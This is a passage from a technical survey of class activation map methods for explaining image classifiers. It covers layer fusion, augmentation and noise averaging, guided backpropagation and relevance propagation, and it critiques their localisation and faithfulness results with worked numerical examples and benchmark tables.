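Pituitary tumours are hard for last-layer maps. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of scans, compared with 12.3% for LayerCAM, the best of the other methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider these failures predictable from the cell count, but the count can't explain most of them. An object placed at random on a grid contains, on average, as many cell centres as its area measured in cells, so a compact tumour with an area of 0.90 cells would contain a centre in nearly nine placements out of ten. Either the maps usually peak in the wrong cell, or the tumours tend to sit between centres.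 The second explanation is possible because the pituitary gland lies on the midline of the head, and a grid with eight columns has no column centred there.

Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells, yet the last-layer map hits meningiomas more than three times as often. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue. For gliomas, the classifier may be relying on swelling outside the outline, in which case a faithful map would score badly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore treat cell coverage as a limit on precision, not a predictor of it. Fusion also added slightly more points for meningiomas (21.7) than for pituitary tumours (20.4), which are a third of the size, and pituitary tumours gained the most only in relative terms.

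### Where the benefit changes sign

In the photographs, which have a wider range of object sizes, fusion raised SVD-Fusion CAM's pointing game score by 21.4 points for objects that cover less than 5% of the image and by 1.0 point for those that cover more than 35%. The trend is clear across groups but weak for individual images, with a rank correlation of -0.158 between an object's area and the gain. Extending the trend to the average tumour size predicts a gain of 17.4 points on the scans, where the measured gain was 17.5, though Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues warn against reading much into the match.

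For large objects, fusion still places the peak slightly better but makes the rest of the map worse. Over all the photographs, it lowered the mean energy share by 0.5 percentage points and IoU by 2.9. For objects covering less than 10% of the image, it raised them by 0.45 and 1.5 points. This is probably because the finer layer sharpens the peak but spreads energy over more detailed structure, which on a large object lowers the scores more than the sharper peak raises them.

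Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller objects. The sign of the difference changed between the groups with mean areas of 9.3% and 6.7% of the image, or 4.5 and 3.3 cells of the 7-by-7 grid, which fits the estimate of four cells. These averages don't give a cut-off for single objects because, judging by the published size bins, the 9.3% group includes every object up to a fifth of the image, or about ten cells.

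The threshold is different again on the scans. Fusion raised the mean energy share for tumours below 5% of the image and lowered it slightly over the full set. The mean tumour areas in those two groups are 1.95% and 3.29% of the image, or 1.2 and 2.1 cells of the 8-by-8 grid. By the same reckoning, the effect of fusion changes sign at about half as many cells as on the photographs. This may be because the fine layer had a weight of one half for the scans and only one third for the photographs. Fusion seems to reliably help more on smaller objects, but the threshold probably depends on how the layers are mixed.

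Some of the loss in IoU comes from how it is measured. The objects in these photographs cover 44% of the image on average, so a broad map overlaps them well. Grad-CAM++ had the highest IoU, 42.8%, while fused SVD-Fusion CAM had 26.1%. For objects below 10% of the image, the fused map led with 33.3%, against 32.6% for HiResCAM. That lead depends on thresholding the maps at half their maximum. At 70% of the maximum, LayerCAM scored 32.7% on the same small objects and the fused map scored 20.8%.

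SVD-Fusion CAM localises well overall compared with single-layer methods. Its lift was 2.31 on the scans and 1.71 on the photographs, compared with 2.02 and 1.63 for HiResCAM. But the evidence comes from only two datasets, each tested with a different but closely related network (EfficientNet-B0 for the photographs and EfficientNet-B1 for the scans), so any difference between the datasets could be due to the networks. The main comparison also included no other method that merges layers, because LayerCAM was applied only at the deepest layer, as in the Winsor-CAM tests. It is therefore unknown how SVD-Fusion CAM compares with fused LayerCAM, Zoom-CAM or Winsor-CAM.

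### Multiplying maps instead of adding them

A different merging rule can also change the outcome. RefineCAM, which Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, introduced, enlarges the maps from a chosen layer and all the deeper layers it uses, then multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L = \prod_{l' \geq l} U(L_{l'})$$

Multiplying the maps keeps a pixel bright only if every layer marks it. This removes early-layer noise that a maximum would pass on at full strength. It also preserves correct zeros, since a zero in any map makes the product zero. But it removes any region that one layer misses, even if the other layers mark it.

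Domeniconi and colleagues scored the maps with ARCC, their own measure, which combines how well a map ranks pixels by their effect on the class probability, how little of the image it highlights, and how similar it stays when the method is run again on the masked image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, multiplying raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On the transformer Swin-Tiny, multiplying lowered ShapleyCAM's score from 0.28 to 0.09, and it made Guided Grad-CAM worse on all four networks tested.

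The baseline in these comparisons is the map from the shallowest layer, which is the noisiest. The comparisons therefore show that deeper layers can clean up a shallow map, but not that the product beats an ordinary last-layer map. ARCC also gives higher scores to compact maps, and multiplying values below 1 makes maps more compact. A second experiment suggests that this affects the results. For four of five methods, the plain product scored higher than the geometric mean, which is a root of the product. Taking a root never changes the order of the pixels, so the product's advantage must come from the parts of ARCC that depend on how concentrated the values are, not from better ranking.

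Multiplication also did better in a network trained specifically to locate birds. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that multiplying in more shallow features improved results, while adding or concatenating more of them did not. Combining the last three layers worked best. That network learned to use the merged features during training, so the result is only indirect evidence about heatmaps computed for a classifier that has already been trained.

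In most studies, the useful layers are near the end of the network. In *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2019), adding the maps from the last two convolutional layers of a VGG network gave the best localisation. Wall and colleagues tested Winsor-CAM on DenseNet121, tuning the percentile to each image, and measured an IoU of 0.450 using the last block of layers, 0.465 using the last two blocks and 0.468 using every layer.

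*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues the opposite, that features from any layer explain a model equally well. Its evidence is that "attribution error", a measure of how exactly the attributions account for the output, is very small at every layer tested. The two findings are compatible because maps from two layers can both account for the whole score and still place it in different parts of the image. A small attribution error therefore doesn't indicate which layer will show a small tumour.

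## Combining maps from altered copies of the image

Earlier layers can provide finer position information. Another approach keeps the last layer, where class information is strongest, and computes a coarse map for each of several altered copies of the image. The cells of a coarse map form a fixed grid, so shifting the image by a few pixels changes where the grid falls on the objects in it. Registration then undoes each shift or rotation to align the maps with the original image. Together, the maps may contain detail that no single map has.

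### Augmented Grad-CAM, step by step

Multi-frame super-resolution merges several slightly offset pictures of a scene into one sharper picture. *Augmented Grad-CAM* (Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, 2020) adapts this technique to heatmaps in four steps.

1. Make 99 copies of the photograph, each rotated by a random angle between -30 and 30 degrees and then shifted by up to 10 pixels in each direction. The original is the hundredth image.
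2. Compute an ordinary Grad-CAM map $g_l$ for each image.
3. Assume that a single unknown map $h$, as large as the photograph, lies behind all 100 coarse maps, so that $g_l \approx D A_l h$. Here $A_l$ applies the rotation and shift of copy $l$, and $D$ shrinks the result to the coarse grid.
4. Find the $h$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_l \lVert D A_l h - g_l\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h) \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert h\rVert_2^2$$

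The first term measures how badly $h$ fits the coarse maps. The second penalises total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours flat areas with sharp edges. The third penalises the sum of squared pixel values, and Morbidelli and colleagues added it because it made the problem more stable. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two penalties, and Morbidelli and colleagues chose them by hand to get good maps on five images.

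They tested the method on ImageNet localisation with VGG-16, drawing boxes at 15% of each map's maximum as Selvaraju and colleagues had done. For comparison, they also merged the same 100 maps in two simpler ways.

| Map | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original image only | 0.5908 | 0.4974 |
| Average of the registered maps | 0.5964 | 0.5025 |
| Maximum of the registered maps | 0.5817 | 0.4859 |
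| Augmented Grad-CAM | 0.5725 | 0.4747 |

Super-resolution lowered the top-1 error by 1.8 percentage points. Taking the maximum at each pixel, which needs no fitting or penalties, lowered it by half as much. Averaging was slightly worse than using a single map, and Morbidelli and colleagues don't explain why.

Morbidelli and colleagues could not reproduce Grad-CAM's published top-1 error of 56.51%. That figure is lower than even Augmented Grad-CAM's 57.25%, but it comes from an evaluation with ten crops per image. The comparison within the table is still fair because all four rows use the same Grad-CAM code. The paper does not measure faithfulness.

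They also applied the method to silicon wafers, using a network that sorts defect patterns into 13 classes. One wafer had both a scratch and a fingerprint-like pattern. The plain Grad-CAM map for "scratch" mostly highlighted the fingerprint, while the combined map was strongest on the scratch. This result is more interesting than a tighter box because the plain map highlighted the wrong pattern, but it's only one example.

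### How much of the detail comes from the penalties

The 100 coarse maps can differ because the grid falls differently on each copy, as the model assumes, or because the network responds differently to a tilted dog, which changes the weights that Grad-CAM gives to the channels. Morbidelli and colleagues regard this variation as useful information. But no single $h$ can account for a change in the network's response, so the fit treats it as error. The shrinking step $D$ is also a simplification, because a cell's receptive field is much larger than the area under it.

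Even if the model were exact, 100 copies would provide too few measurements to determine a value for every pixel. VGG-16's last convolutional layer gives 14 × 14 = 196 values per copy, or 19,600 for 100 copies, while a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. Many high-resolution maps therefore fit the coarse ones equally well, and the penalties determine which one the method returns.

For example, suppose the true map of a one-dimensional, four-pixel image is (0, 0, 4, 0). The coarse map contains the average of pixels 1 and 2, which is 0, and the average of pixels 3 and 4, which is 2. If the image is shifted cyclically one pixel to the left, the first pixel moves to the end. The new coarse map contains the average of pixels 2 and 3, which is 2, and the average of pixels 4 and 1, which is 0.

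The shifted copy adds information. The original coarse map can't distinguish pixel 3 from pixel 4. If every pixel takes the value of its cell, the two registered maps are (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2, 0). Their average is (0, 1, 2, 1), which peaks at pixel 3, the correct pixel.

But the two coarse maps don't determine the true one. Every map of the form

$$(t,\; -t,\; 4+t,\; -t)$$

fits all four measurements exactly, because adding $t$ to one pixel and subtracting it from the next leaves the average of the pair unchanged. Further one-pixel shifts only produce the same pairs again. Some extra rule has to choose $t$.

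| Rule | $t$ | Fine map |
|---|---|---|
| No negative values | 0 | (0, 0, 4, 0) |
| Smallest sum of squares | -1 | (-1, 1, 3, 1) |
| Smallest sum of absolute differences between neighbours | -2 | (-2, 2, 2, 2) |

(The last rule doesn't count the step from pixel 4 back to pixel 1.) Only the rule against negative values recovers the true values. The sum-of-squares rule keeps the peak but lowers it, and the total-variation rule leaves three pixels tied for the highest value. Both also produce a negative value, although neither coarse map contains one.

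Augmented Grad-CAM's objective contains these two penalties and no ban on negative values. For $t$ between -2 and 0, the absolute differences add up to $8 + 2t$ and the squares to $4t^2 + 8t + 16$. If both penalties are very weak compared with the first term, the objective therefore picks

$$t = -1 - \frac{\lambda}{2\mu}$$

with -2 as the lower limit. Equal constants give $t = -1.5$ and a map of (-1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5). The height of the peak above its neighbours thus depends on the ratio of two numbers that a person set by eye.

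Banning negative values works here only because the true map contains zeros. If the true map were (1, 1, 5, 1), every $t$ between -1 and 1 would give another non-negative map with the same averages. Rotated copies help more than extra shifts because their cells lie at an angle to the original pixels and average them in new combinations. They rule out more of the maps that fit, but they can't single out one map while there are fewer measurements than pixels.

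Later methods with similar names are simpler. Augmented Grad-CAM++ (2023) rotates and shifts the image in much the same way, computes a Grad-CAM++ map for each copy, combines the maps and enlarges the result by bilinear interpolation. It has no penalties to tune. The last step is called super-resolution, but bilinear interpolation adds no detail, so any gain in detail has to come from combining the maps.

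### Enlarged copies and crops

Enlarging the image produces a finer grid directly. An object that covers 2% of a photograph covers about one cell of ResNet-50's 7-by-7 grid. If the photograph is enlarged to four times its width and height, the object covers about 16 cells, well above the four that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels on each side, and use a copy only if the network still predicts the same class. From each copy they take the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer and resize both to the size of the original image. They average the activations over the copies, average the gradients separately, and then multiply the two averages:

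$$L(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar{g}^k(p)\,\bar{A}^k(p)\Big)$$

CAMERAS keeps a separate weight for every position, as HiResCAM does, and relies on averaging across copies to reduce the noise in the gradients. Because it averages the gradients and activations separately before multiplying them, it can highlight a position where element-wise weighting gives zero in every copy. For example, a channel might have a gradient of 4 and an activation of 0 at some position in one copy, and a gradient of 0 and an activation of 4 in another. Gradient times activation is zero in both copies, but the average gradient and average activation are both 2, so CAMERAS gives the position a value of 4.

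Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger copies can only make the map more accurate. They base this on two lemmas, which state that interpolating a map to a given size loses less if the map starts closer to that size. This is reasonable for coarse and fine versions of one underlying map, but enlarging a photograph makes the network compute new activations, for objects that may be much larger than those it was trained on. The lemmas don't establish that these activations are a better guide to the original decision. Jalwana and colleagues also conjecture that their maps will always pass weight-randomisation tests if the interpolation is simple enough. They show a ResNet example in which the map breaks down as soon as the classifier's weights are random, but they offer no proof.

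*SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, keeps the network's input at its usual size. It enlarges the photograph to as many as 12 sizes and cuts each version into crops of 224 by 224 pixels, which produced 303 crops for one photograph. A forward pass gives each crop a class score, and the user can discard the lowest-scoring crops to save time. Any saliency method can make a map for each remaining crop. SESS rescales these maps to run from 0 to 1, returns them to their crops' positions in the image, multiplies each by its crop's class score and averages them.

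SESS leaves out zeros when it averages the maps at each pixel. Tursun and colleagues do this because a crop's map is blank outside the crop, and those blanks shouldn't count as evidence. But the rule also leaves out real zeros inside the crop, so one noisy map can set a pixel's value even when all the others correctly give it 0. Suppose ten crops, each with a score of 1, cover a pixel, and nine maps give it 0 while one gives it 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.09, but SESS returns 0.9.

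Both papers report pointing game results on the same datasets, using the same software, and their scores for Grad-CAM are identical. For these results, SESS used ten image sizes and discarded 99% of the crops.

| Method | VOC 2007, VGG-16 | VOC 2007, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the photograph | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
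| CAMERAS | 86.2% | 94.2% | 55.4% | 69.9% |
| SESS with Grad-CAM | 90.4% | 93.0% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

The gains are largest on COCO, whose photographs tend to contain smaller objects and more of them. With ResNet-50, on the difficult part of COCO (images with small objects and distractors), Grad-CAM scored 52.3%, SESS 63.2% and CAMERAS 66.4%. With VGG-16, CAMERAS barely differed from Grad-CAM. Jalwana and colleagues attribute this to ResNet being the better classifier. Another possibility is that VGG-16's fully connected layers work poorly on enlarged images, since SESS, which keeps every input at the normal size, did improve the VGG-16 maps.

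SESS changed the faithfulness scores much less than the localisation scores. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the insertion score rose from 68.1 to 68.6 and the deletion score improved from 12.1 to 11.3. On VGG-16, the deletion score improved from 9.1 to 8.1, but the insertion score fell from 60.6 to 60.3. The better localisation was therefore not evidence that faithfulness had improved as much.

This may be partly because each map explains the score of its own crop. In the earlier example, the network recognises cars partly by the road. A crop around the car leaves out the road, and a crop of the road alone probably has a low score for "car", so it gets little weight in the average. The merged map could then mark the car much more strongly, and the road more weakly, than a map explaining the network's decision about the whole photograph should.

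Jitter-CAM also uses crops, but offsets them only slightly from one another. It combines their coarse maps on a finer grid, similar to the four-pixel example, where averaging two shifted maps produced a peak at the right pixel.

The amount of computation depends on the number and size of the copies. Augmented Grad-CAM needs 100 forward and backward passes and then solves the fitting problem. CAMERAS needs far fewer passes, but its largest copy has about 20 times as many pixels as a standard image, and computation in the convolutional layers grows in proportion. Tursun and colleagues timed Grad-CAM at 0.03 seconds per image. Adding SESS at 12 sizes raised this to 3.96 seconds, or to 0.70 seconds with 99% of the crops discarded.

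### Averaging over noise

Random noise gives another set of copies, and these need no registration because nothing in the picture moves. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the idea to clean up speckled maps of the gradient at each pixel. It adds independent random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to every pixel, computes a map $S$ for each noisy copy and averages:

$$\bar{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

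The standard deviation $\sigma$ is usually 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values in the image, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The same averaging works with other methods, including guided backpropagation. *SmoothGrad* also found that adding noise during training makes its maps cleaner, and that this effect adds to that of averaging. However, training with noise changes the network being explained.

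If $S$ is the signed gradient of a score $f$, the average has an exact meaning. For a large number of copies it approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a different function, the network's average score over noisy copies. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = -0.5$, where the gradient is zero, and noise that is either -1 or 1 with equal probability. The copies lie at -1.5 and 0.5, their gradients are 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. So the smoothed map reports a sensitivity that the network has nearby but not at the input itself. (The identity fails if the method takes absolute values before averaging, as some versions do.)

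In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe smoothing as explaining a surrogate for the model. They argue that smoothing makes explanations simpler but less faithful, and they measure the resulting distortion, which they call the explanation gap.

*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) brought noise averaging to class activation maps by smoothing the gradients that Grad-CAM++ uses. It reported sharper maps and better localisation on a few images, but larger tests were much less favourable. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with others, including its own, on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for VGG-16. Maximum sensitivity measures how far a map can change under small changes to the image.

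| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.121 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.194 | 0.115 |

Smooth Grad-CAM++ took about 20 times as long as Grad-CAM++ on the small images of CIFAR-10, and it did worse on all three quality measures. It also had the worst insertion and deletion scores of the ten methods tested on ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The evidence on stability is mixed, because it did better than Grad-CAM on two other measures of stability. The noise may be one cause of its high sensitivity. If the software draws new noise for every map, two maps can differ even when the network responds to both images in the same way.

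The stability figures in this study also warrant some caution. Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM are quite different methods, yet they have identical values for seven of the eight measures in one table. Buono and colleagues excluded these two methods, along with HiResCAM, from another stability test because their maps went blank under tiny changes. That looks more like a software problem than a property of the methods.

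### Expected Grad-CAM and saturation

Noise averaging does little to fix saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient has fallen to zero. In the earlier example, where the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$ and $a = 3$, the gradient stays at zero in every noisy copy that keeps $a$ above 1.

Integrated gradients, an older method for single pixels, instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 3$, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by 3, the total change in $a$, gives 1, the full change in the score. Integrated Grad-CAM applies this idea to Grad-CAM, but its fixed baseline is a weakness. If the baseline is a black image, the black parts of a photograph don't change along the path and get too little credit.

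Expected Grad-CAM therefore draws its baselines at random from a set of reference images. For each draw, Buono and colleagues blend the baseline $x'$ with the photograph $x$ in a random proportion $\alpha$ and compute the gradients for the blend. Leaving out an additional smoothing factor, the weight of channel $k$ is

$$w_k^c = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}^k(x - x')\;\frac{\partial y^c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right]$$

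where $F^k(x - x')$ is what channel $k$ produces when its input is the difference between the two images. The map is then the usual weighted sum of channels, followed by a ReLU.

Expected Grad-CAM improves on Grad-CAM by small to moderate amounts in the standard tests. The insertion score rose from 0.60 to 0.65 on VGG-16 and from 0.86 to 0.87 on ResNet-50, and the deletion scores barely changed. The method reduces infidelity much more. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts for an altered image and the change that actually occurs. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, it fell from 1,592 to 4.7 in the paper's units, but this test is less independent because Buono and colleagues designed the weights to reduce infidelity.

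In the published version, *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) prove that weights minimise infidelity if and only if they satisfy completeness. Methods based on SmoothGrad violate completeness, so they can't be optimal by this measure. But the heatmap can violate completeness even when the weights satisfy it. Suppose a layer has one cell that passes its input on unchanged, and the score is twice the activation. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 3 changes the score by 6. The formula gives a matching weight of 3 × 2 = 6, but the heatmap multiplies this weight by the activation again and returns 18. Like other methods with one weight per channel, Expected Grad-CAM can also highlight cells that the classifier ignores.

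*Soft Local Completeness* (2025) argues, by contrast, that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Several methods without it do well in tests, and rescaling any map at the end makes it complete. The proof by Buono and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it concerns one particular score and an explanation can be good or bad in other ways.

### What averaging guarantees

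One guarantee is that the map moves with the image. Let $G$ be a set of operations such as turns and flips, and average the registered maps over all of them:

$$\bar{S}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} T^{-1} S(Tx)$$

Suppose $G$ is a complete group, which means that it contains the inverse of every operation and the combination of any two. If someone first applies an operation $R$ from the group to the photograph, the network processes the copies $TRx$. Writing $U = TR$, so that $T^{-1} = R\,U^{-1}$, gives

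$$\bar{S}(Rx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} T^{-1} S(TRx) = R\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{U \in G} U^{-1} S(Ux) = R\,\bar{S}(x)$$

For a square image, rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with and without a mirror flip, form a group of eight transformations. They are exact because they only rearrange pixels. Giving the photograph a quarter turn produces the same eight copies in a different order, so the combined map turns with the photograph and is otherwise unchanged. The original and its mirror image form a smaller group, which needs two passes.

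Random rotations between -30 and 30 degrees don't form a group. Turning the photograph by 20 degrees beforehand shifts the range covered by the copies to between -10 and 50 degrees. Rotating by these angles also requires interpolation and leaves blank corners. For the wafers, Morbidelli and colleagues used random rotations through the full circle, which come closer to the guarantee but meet it only on average over many draws.

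This guarantee is also weak, because a blank map satisfies it, and so does an edge detector that doesn't use the network. A network trained on upright photographs may also respond oddly to an upside-down car, and the map from that response is included in the average.

Taking more copies reduces sampling error. If independent random copies give a pixel the value $m$ on average, with standard deviation $s$, and the correct value is $v$, the average of $n$ copies has an expected squared error of

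$$(m - v)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More copies shrink only the second part. In the two-by-two network whose classifier reads one cell, Grad-CAM gave an ignored cell a value of 3 where the correct value was 0. If altered copies give that cell 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, then 100 copies yield a value of about 3 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The average is more repeatable than a single map but no closer to the truth. (With added noise, such averages can also support stability certificates, which apply to the smoothed map.)

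In the fitting step of Augmented Grad-CAM, any positive $\mu$ makes the objective strictly convex, so exactly one map minimises it. The squared penalty also ensures that if the 100 coarse maps together change by $\delta$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the fitted map changes by at most $\delta/(2\sqrt{\mu})$. But these guarantees hold for any coarse maps, including those of an untrained network. In the four-pixel example, a very weak squared penalty used alone gives a unique but wrong answer close to (-1, 1, 3, 1).

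Averaging can remove guarantees that hold for the individual maps. If each copy's map sums to that copy's class score, and aligning the maps preserves their sums, the averaged map sums to the average score rather than the original image's score. For example, if the original scores 8 and its mirror image scores 4, the averaged map sums to 6.

Combining maps doesn't preserve the zeros that HiResCAM gives to unused cells either. In the VGG-16 network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, the lowest 54 rows of pixels cannot affect the output. Shifting the photograph up by 10 pixels moves ten of its rows out of that region, and a correct map of the shifted copy may highlight them. Registration then moves the highlight back into the region, although those rows had no influence on the decision about the original photograph.

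This can happen even if every map is correct for its own copy. Suppose a network relies only on a dog's head in the original image and only on its tail in the mirror image. With the head's value listed first, the registered maps are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and their average is (2, 2). The average correctly shows that both parts matter across the two inputs, but the tail's value should be 0 for the original image.

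## Passing relevance back through the network and fitting maps to image edges

Augmentation-based methods get extra detail from the network's responses to altered copies of the image. The methods in this section use only the original image and replace plain upsampling. Some pass a map from a deep layer back through the network to layers with finer grids, or to the pixels. Others fit the map to the edges in the image. The two approaches are similar in that much of the detail gained by going back through the network also comes from the image itself.

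### Guided Grad-CAM and the redrawn image

Guided Grad-CAM masks the finer map from guided backpropagation by multiplying it by the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap. If the heatmap is 2 on a dog's head and 0 in the background, and the guided map is 3 along the outline of an ear and 0.1 in smooth fur, the product is 6 on the outline, 0.2 in the fur and 0 in the background.

Guided backpropagation differs from an ordinary gradient only at the ReLUs. Let $y$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the gradient that arrives from the layers above. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on whenever $y$ is positive. Guided backpropagation passes on

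$$T = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } y > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This small change produces much cleaner pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, and their explanation weakens the case for the method.

Guided backpropagation can reproduce an image that has no effect on the class score. For example, suppose an image patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and a layer has eight filters, two copies each of (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1). In each pair, the class score counts one copy's output with a weight of 1 and the other's with a weight of -1. The copies always cancel, so the score and its true gradient are zero whatever the patch contains. On the patch (1, 0), both copies of (1, 1) and both copies of (1, -1) are active. Guided backpropagation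 drops the copies with negative weights and adds up the remaining active filters, which gives (1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0). This is the original patch, twice as bright. For the patch (0, 1), the result is (0, 2). The map would be the same for a second class with all the weights reversed.

Nie and colleagues prove a general version for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a linear classifier and random normal weights. With enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class approximates the input image, up to scale. The filters that are active on a patch all have a positive dot product with it, so their average points towards the patch. In the ordinary gradient, the classifier's positive and negative weights cancel this average and leave noise.

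Small filters make the effect easy to achieve. With 3×3 filters on a colour image, the theory requires at most about a thousand filters to bring the error below 0.1. In experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 random filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

Trained filters respond only to some patterns, so the reconstruction is partial, and patches without edges tend to disappear. Nie and colleagues argue that what remains is still nearly the same for every class, partly because the weights into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar histograms. Similar histograms don't guarantee similar gradients, so their tests are better evidence than this step of the derivation. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching from one random class to another changed the guided maps far less than the ordinary gradient maps. Nie and colleagues also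 altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but had almost no effect on the guided map.

In Guided Grad-CAM, nearly all the information about the class comes from the coarse map. If Grad-CAM's blob covers a dog's ear and part of a fence, the product outlines both, and one outline may be sharper only because that edge has more contrast in the photograph. The fine lines are not evidence that the network used the ear rather than the fence.

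### Relevance propagation and what it conserves

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then among the units of the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) gives the basic rule, which in slightly different notation is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

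Here $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the upper layer, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the lower layer and $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them. Each lower unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the upper unit's input.

If an upper unit has three inputs with activations (2, 1, 1) and weights (3, -2, 2), the inputs contribute 6, -2 and 2, which add up to 6. If the unit's relevance is also 6, the basic rule divides it into 6, -2 and 2.

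A popular variant, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. These are 6 and 2, which total 8, so the first input receives 6/8 of the relevance, or 4.5, the third receives 2/8, or 1.5, and the second receives none.

Both results add up to 6. The fractions for each upper unit always add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixels' relevance adds up to the class score. LRP researchers call this property conservation, and it is the same as completeness. But it doesn't determine how the relevance should be divided among the inputs. Dividing the 6 equally into (2, 2, 2) would also conserve the total, as would giving all of it to the second input, even though removing that input would raise the unit's output from 6 to 8. The basic rule reflects this negative effect by assigning the second input -2, but the $z^+$ rule assigns it 0.

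In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, so it has the same noise. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes this equivalence as a reason to question the rule's usefulness. The rule can also produce huge values because it divides by a sum of positive and negative terms, which may nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and -4.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 50 and -49. A common remedy adds a small constant to the denominator, but this breaks conservation. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs receive 25 and -24.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

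### Relevance-CAM

Relevance propagation can also stop at an intermediate layer and supply the channel weights for a class activation map. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, do this because gradients become noisy in the earlier layers of deep networks. They propagate relevance with the $z^+$ rule down to the chosen layer, add up the relevance in each channel and use the sums as weights:

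$$L = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \sum_{p} R_k(p)$$

where $A^k$ is channel $k$ and $R_k(p)$ is its relevance at cell $p$.

The $z^+$ rule alone is only weakly sensitive to the choice of class, so Lee and colleagues use contrastive starting values. If there are $N$ classes and the target's score is $y$, the target starts with a relevance of $y$ and every other class with $-y/(N-1)$. With four classes and a score of 6, the starting values are 6, -2, -2 and -2. They add up to zero, and the later steps conserve that total. With this start, $\alpha_k$ measures how a channel's relevance for the target differs from its relevance for the other classes. Lee and colleagues interpret $\alpha_k$ as the channel's contribution to the class score, but these values no longer add up to the score.

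They compared methods on ImageNet photographs by keeping only the half of each image that a method's map ranked highest and measuring the average drop in the class probability, where a smaller drop is better.

| Method | ResNet-50, second of four stages | ResNet-50, last stage | VGG-16, third pooling layer | VGG-16, last pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 23.13 | 85.43 | 23.15 |
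| Grad-CAM++ | 71.15 | 22.03 | 86.77 | 22.98 |
| Score-CAM | 56.59 | 21.89 | 76.11 | 21.22 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02 | 21.53 | 72.25 | 22.42 |

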